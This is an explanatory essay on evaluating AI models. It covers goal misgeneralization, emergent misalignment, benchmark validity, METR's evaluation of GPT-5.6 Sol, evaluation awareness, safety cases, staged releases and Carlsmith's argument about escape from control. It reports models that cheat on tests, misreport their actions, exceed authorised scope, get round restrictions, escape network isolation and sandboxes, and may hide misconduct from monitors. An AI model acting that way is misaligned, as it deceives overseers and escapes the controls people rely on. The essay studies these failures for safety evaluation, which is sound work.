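Even "move right" is a simplification. The agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had also learned different substitutes for the coin, so such an agent may not have a single goal.

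Agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse looked for cheese, agents trained with the cheese near the top right corner kept relying on its location until the researchers had spread it over quite a large region. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, and somebody has to know what to vary. The CoinRun levels already varied a lot, but only in ways that taught the agent to play well.

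In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When Langosco and colleagues offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between the two. People can tell a language model which they want, but instructions also leave much unspecified, and an agent may receive more than one set of them.

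### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. For example, a chatbot trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the change is broad but uneven, so some evaluation questions reveal much more of it than others. A short test can easily miss such a fault. If the fault shows up on 5% of questions, a tester who picks 20 at random has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

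The researchers tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example, which suggests that the damage was not an accident of one training run, though a better version could still exist. They also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations. The shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on the evaluation prompts, which may help explain how the effect spreads from one subject to another.

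They found that activations on the evaluation prompts, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores after it, which is their most useful result for judging a model in advance. A developer might use these predictions to choose which questions to test first. As with other predictions from a model's internals, someone has to calibrate them on models whose behaviour is already known.

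A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on its discharge letters would therefore have to repeat the original developer's safety tests, including those on subjects that don't appear in the letters.

### What an exam score measures

Most published evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. This is hard to establish for an ability such as reasoning, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. Social scientists call a theoretical quantity of this kind a construct.

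*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, takes its categories of validity from psychological testing. Face validity means that a test looks like a reasonable measure of the ability being tested. Content validity means that its tasks cover every important aspect of that ability. Convergent validity means that scores correlate, as they should, with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity means that they don't correlate with scores on tests of different ones.

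*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses these last two requirements with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼθ + εⱼ,

where θ is the hidden ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and εⱼ is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If two mathematics benchmarks have λ values of 0.9 and 0.8, and nothing else links them, their scores across many models will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose both also correlate at 0.7 with a test of reading. Then they probably measure something more general than mathematics, such as the size of the model. Leaked questions could raise the correlations as well, if the models that had seen one test's questions had usually seen the other's.

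People often give models exams written for humans, such as medical licensing exams. These exams are useful for humans because those who score well usually turn out to be competent. Someone who has learned enough to answer questions about drug doses has normally also learned to notice when a chart lacks the patient's weight, so the exam needn't test for that. A language model learned from text, perhaps including old exam papers, and may have either skill without the other.

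An exam's record comes from human candidates, so giving the exam to a model is a distribution shift in who takes it. Testers can address this by checking whether models with higher exam scores also do better at the real work. This requires a track record from earlier models, and the relationship between scores and work may not hold for the next one.

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks. METR reports a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR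 scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

No rule for scoring cheating is clearly right. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first rule assumes that the model couldn't have solved those three tasks honestly. The second assumes that it cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't. The third measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, which matters for some risks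 but isn't programming skill.

Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This is a sensible use of prior evidence, but an argument from the trend would be least reliable for a model that departed from it. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

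### When a model recognises a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Every test in this field relies on the assumption that the model would behave the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate r otherwise. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the testers will observe a rate of r(1 − a). A thousand trials without misbehaviour would normally put an upper limit of 0.3% on r. If the model recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 are informative and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the trials put no limit on r.

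Testers can't simply remove the trials in which a model recognised the test, because it may do so without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The remaining trials are also the ones that looked most ordinary, so they may have offered fewer temptations. METR had much the same problem when it discarded cheating attempts. But recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and trials where it makes no difference count in full. Under OpenAI's proposed training guidelines, developers would track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

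Good results can be harder to interpret than bad ones. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misconduct by its models, including cheating and concealment, because this suggests OpenAI would also catch more serious tendencies. If future models showed far less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result rules out a model that misbehaves openly, but it doesn't help distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misconduct. METR says telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which the usual tests before release don't provide.

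METR's reassurance seems only partly justified. OpenAI's monitoring caught some misconduct, which shows that it works for misconduct of that kind, but not how much it missed.

### A release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which press reports did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

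The model had improved in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. The improvement and the fault may be closely related, because a model that is more likely to push through a technical obstacle may also be more likely to push through a limit its user has set.

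This judgement was about a model without a track record, and the evidence for it seems fairly strong. The tests compared two versions of a model, which is easier than forecasting how often either would misbehave in use. Evaluation awareness also matters less for a failed test than for a passed one. A model that recognises a test would presumably behave better in it, so misconduct there would, if anything, understate how badly the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The main doubt is whether the tests were so contrived that the behaviour would rarely occur in practice, which nobody can check because the public never used the model.

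OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If the company revised its model until it passed the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had done badly on, a pass would be weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. Held-out scores are also weaker evidence once developers have used them to choose among models.

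### The case for continuing a training run

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published a further proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case, which companies in safety-critical industries often have to present, is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

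A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. The document must cover how the training discourages misconduct and how the developer contains the model and monitors its actions. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem undermines the argument, the company must carry out a plan to pause every run that relies on that argument.

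The dissenting report is a good idea because the people who build a model find it hard to imagine what they have overlooked. But the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants the model.

The words "in a given context" are hard to apply to a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. A training run is more manageable because the developer decides which computers and networks the model can reach. But training keeps changing the model, so tests of today's version are only indirect evidence about next week's. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on containment and monitoring, which stay the same while the model changes.

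By November OpenAI had extended the approach. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains access to more of the world, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, the hardest property to test, after public release, when the conditions the model will face are hardest to list.

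Engineers can test claims about containment more directly. For example, OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. Anyone with access can give the order and time the result. Such claims can also be false. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains them without a live internet connection.

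### Learning from small failures

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models in stages is that tests always miss something. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company first gave a limited number of its own staff access to the model, and they soon saw failures that the existing tests had not detected. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around restrictions meant to prevent this.

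Earlier models had given up at the same point. Their good conduct therefore came partly from limited ability and persistence, and was poor evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. It then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The rerun is weak evidence about how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of misconduct, since it covered only known problems. More encouragingly, OpenAI found that improvement on the tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

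If each stage of a release has ten times as many uses as everything before it, the earlier formula for clean records gives a model with no failures so far only about a 9% chance of getting through the next stage without one. Good prior evidence would raise that figure, but a developer who expands this quickly should generally expect new failures. Releasing in stages justifies trust only if the developer notices those failures and can recover from them.

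The effects of a model's actions can't always be fully undone. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the model's technique and used it in their own entries. Although that did no great harm, testing a model carries risks of its own, even before any stage of release. In July, unreleased OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

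### First uses that allow no mistakes

Some failures might leave no chance to recover. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith considers situations in which an advanced AI could escape human control, so that safety depends on its choosing not to. Developers can't test that choice directly without risking an escape, so they have to train and test the AI in safe situations and hope that its behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and regards it as the most fundamental problem in controlling what an AI is motivated to do.

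He also gives reasons why the problem might be manageable. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. And an AI only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every possible one.

Both analogies depend on evidence that is scarce for a new kind of AI. We trust a friend because we have known them for years and know what people are like in general. The Moon landing followed rehearsals, including one in which a crew flew the lander to about 15 km above the surface. The Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal, but a model may act differently if it recognises that it is in one. Carlsmith himself lists this kind of adversarial behaviour among the complications. He also lists that people may be unable to tell whether an AI's work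 is honest, and that nobody can yet read its reasoning from its internals with much confidence.

Varied testing can still achieve a lot, because developers can do something psychologists can't do with people: run one AI through an enormous number of safe situations, changing one detail at a time to see what triggers bad behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will soon undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in the positions where trust matters most. He also points out that an AI that lies or cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to seize power when it can. The failures in OpenAI's reports are therefore a warning about conduct within tasks, but much less direct evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

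The two positions disagree less about the method than about how widely it applies. Carlsmith accepts that getting through the first dangerous situation safely would be meaningful evidence that the approach works. But each new kind of dangerous situation is another first attempt, and as AIs become more capable, fewer tests are safe to run. Developers can keep more tests safe by restricting the model's access, for instance to the internet, but this makes the tests less like the conditions in which people want to use the model.
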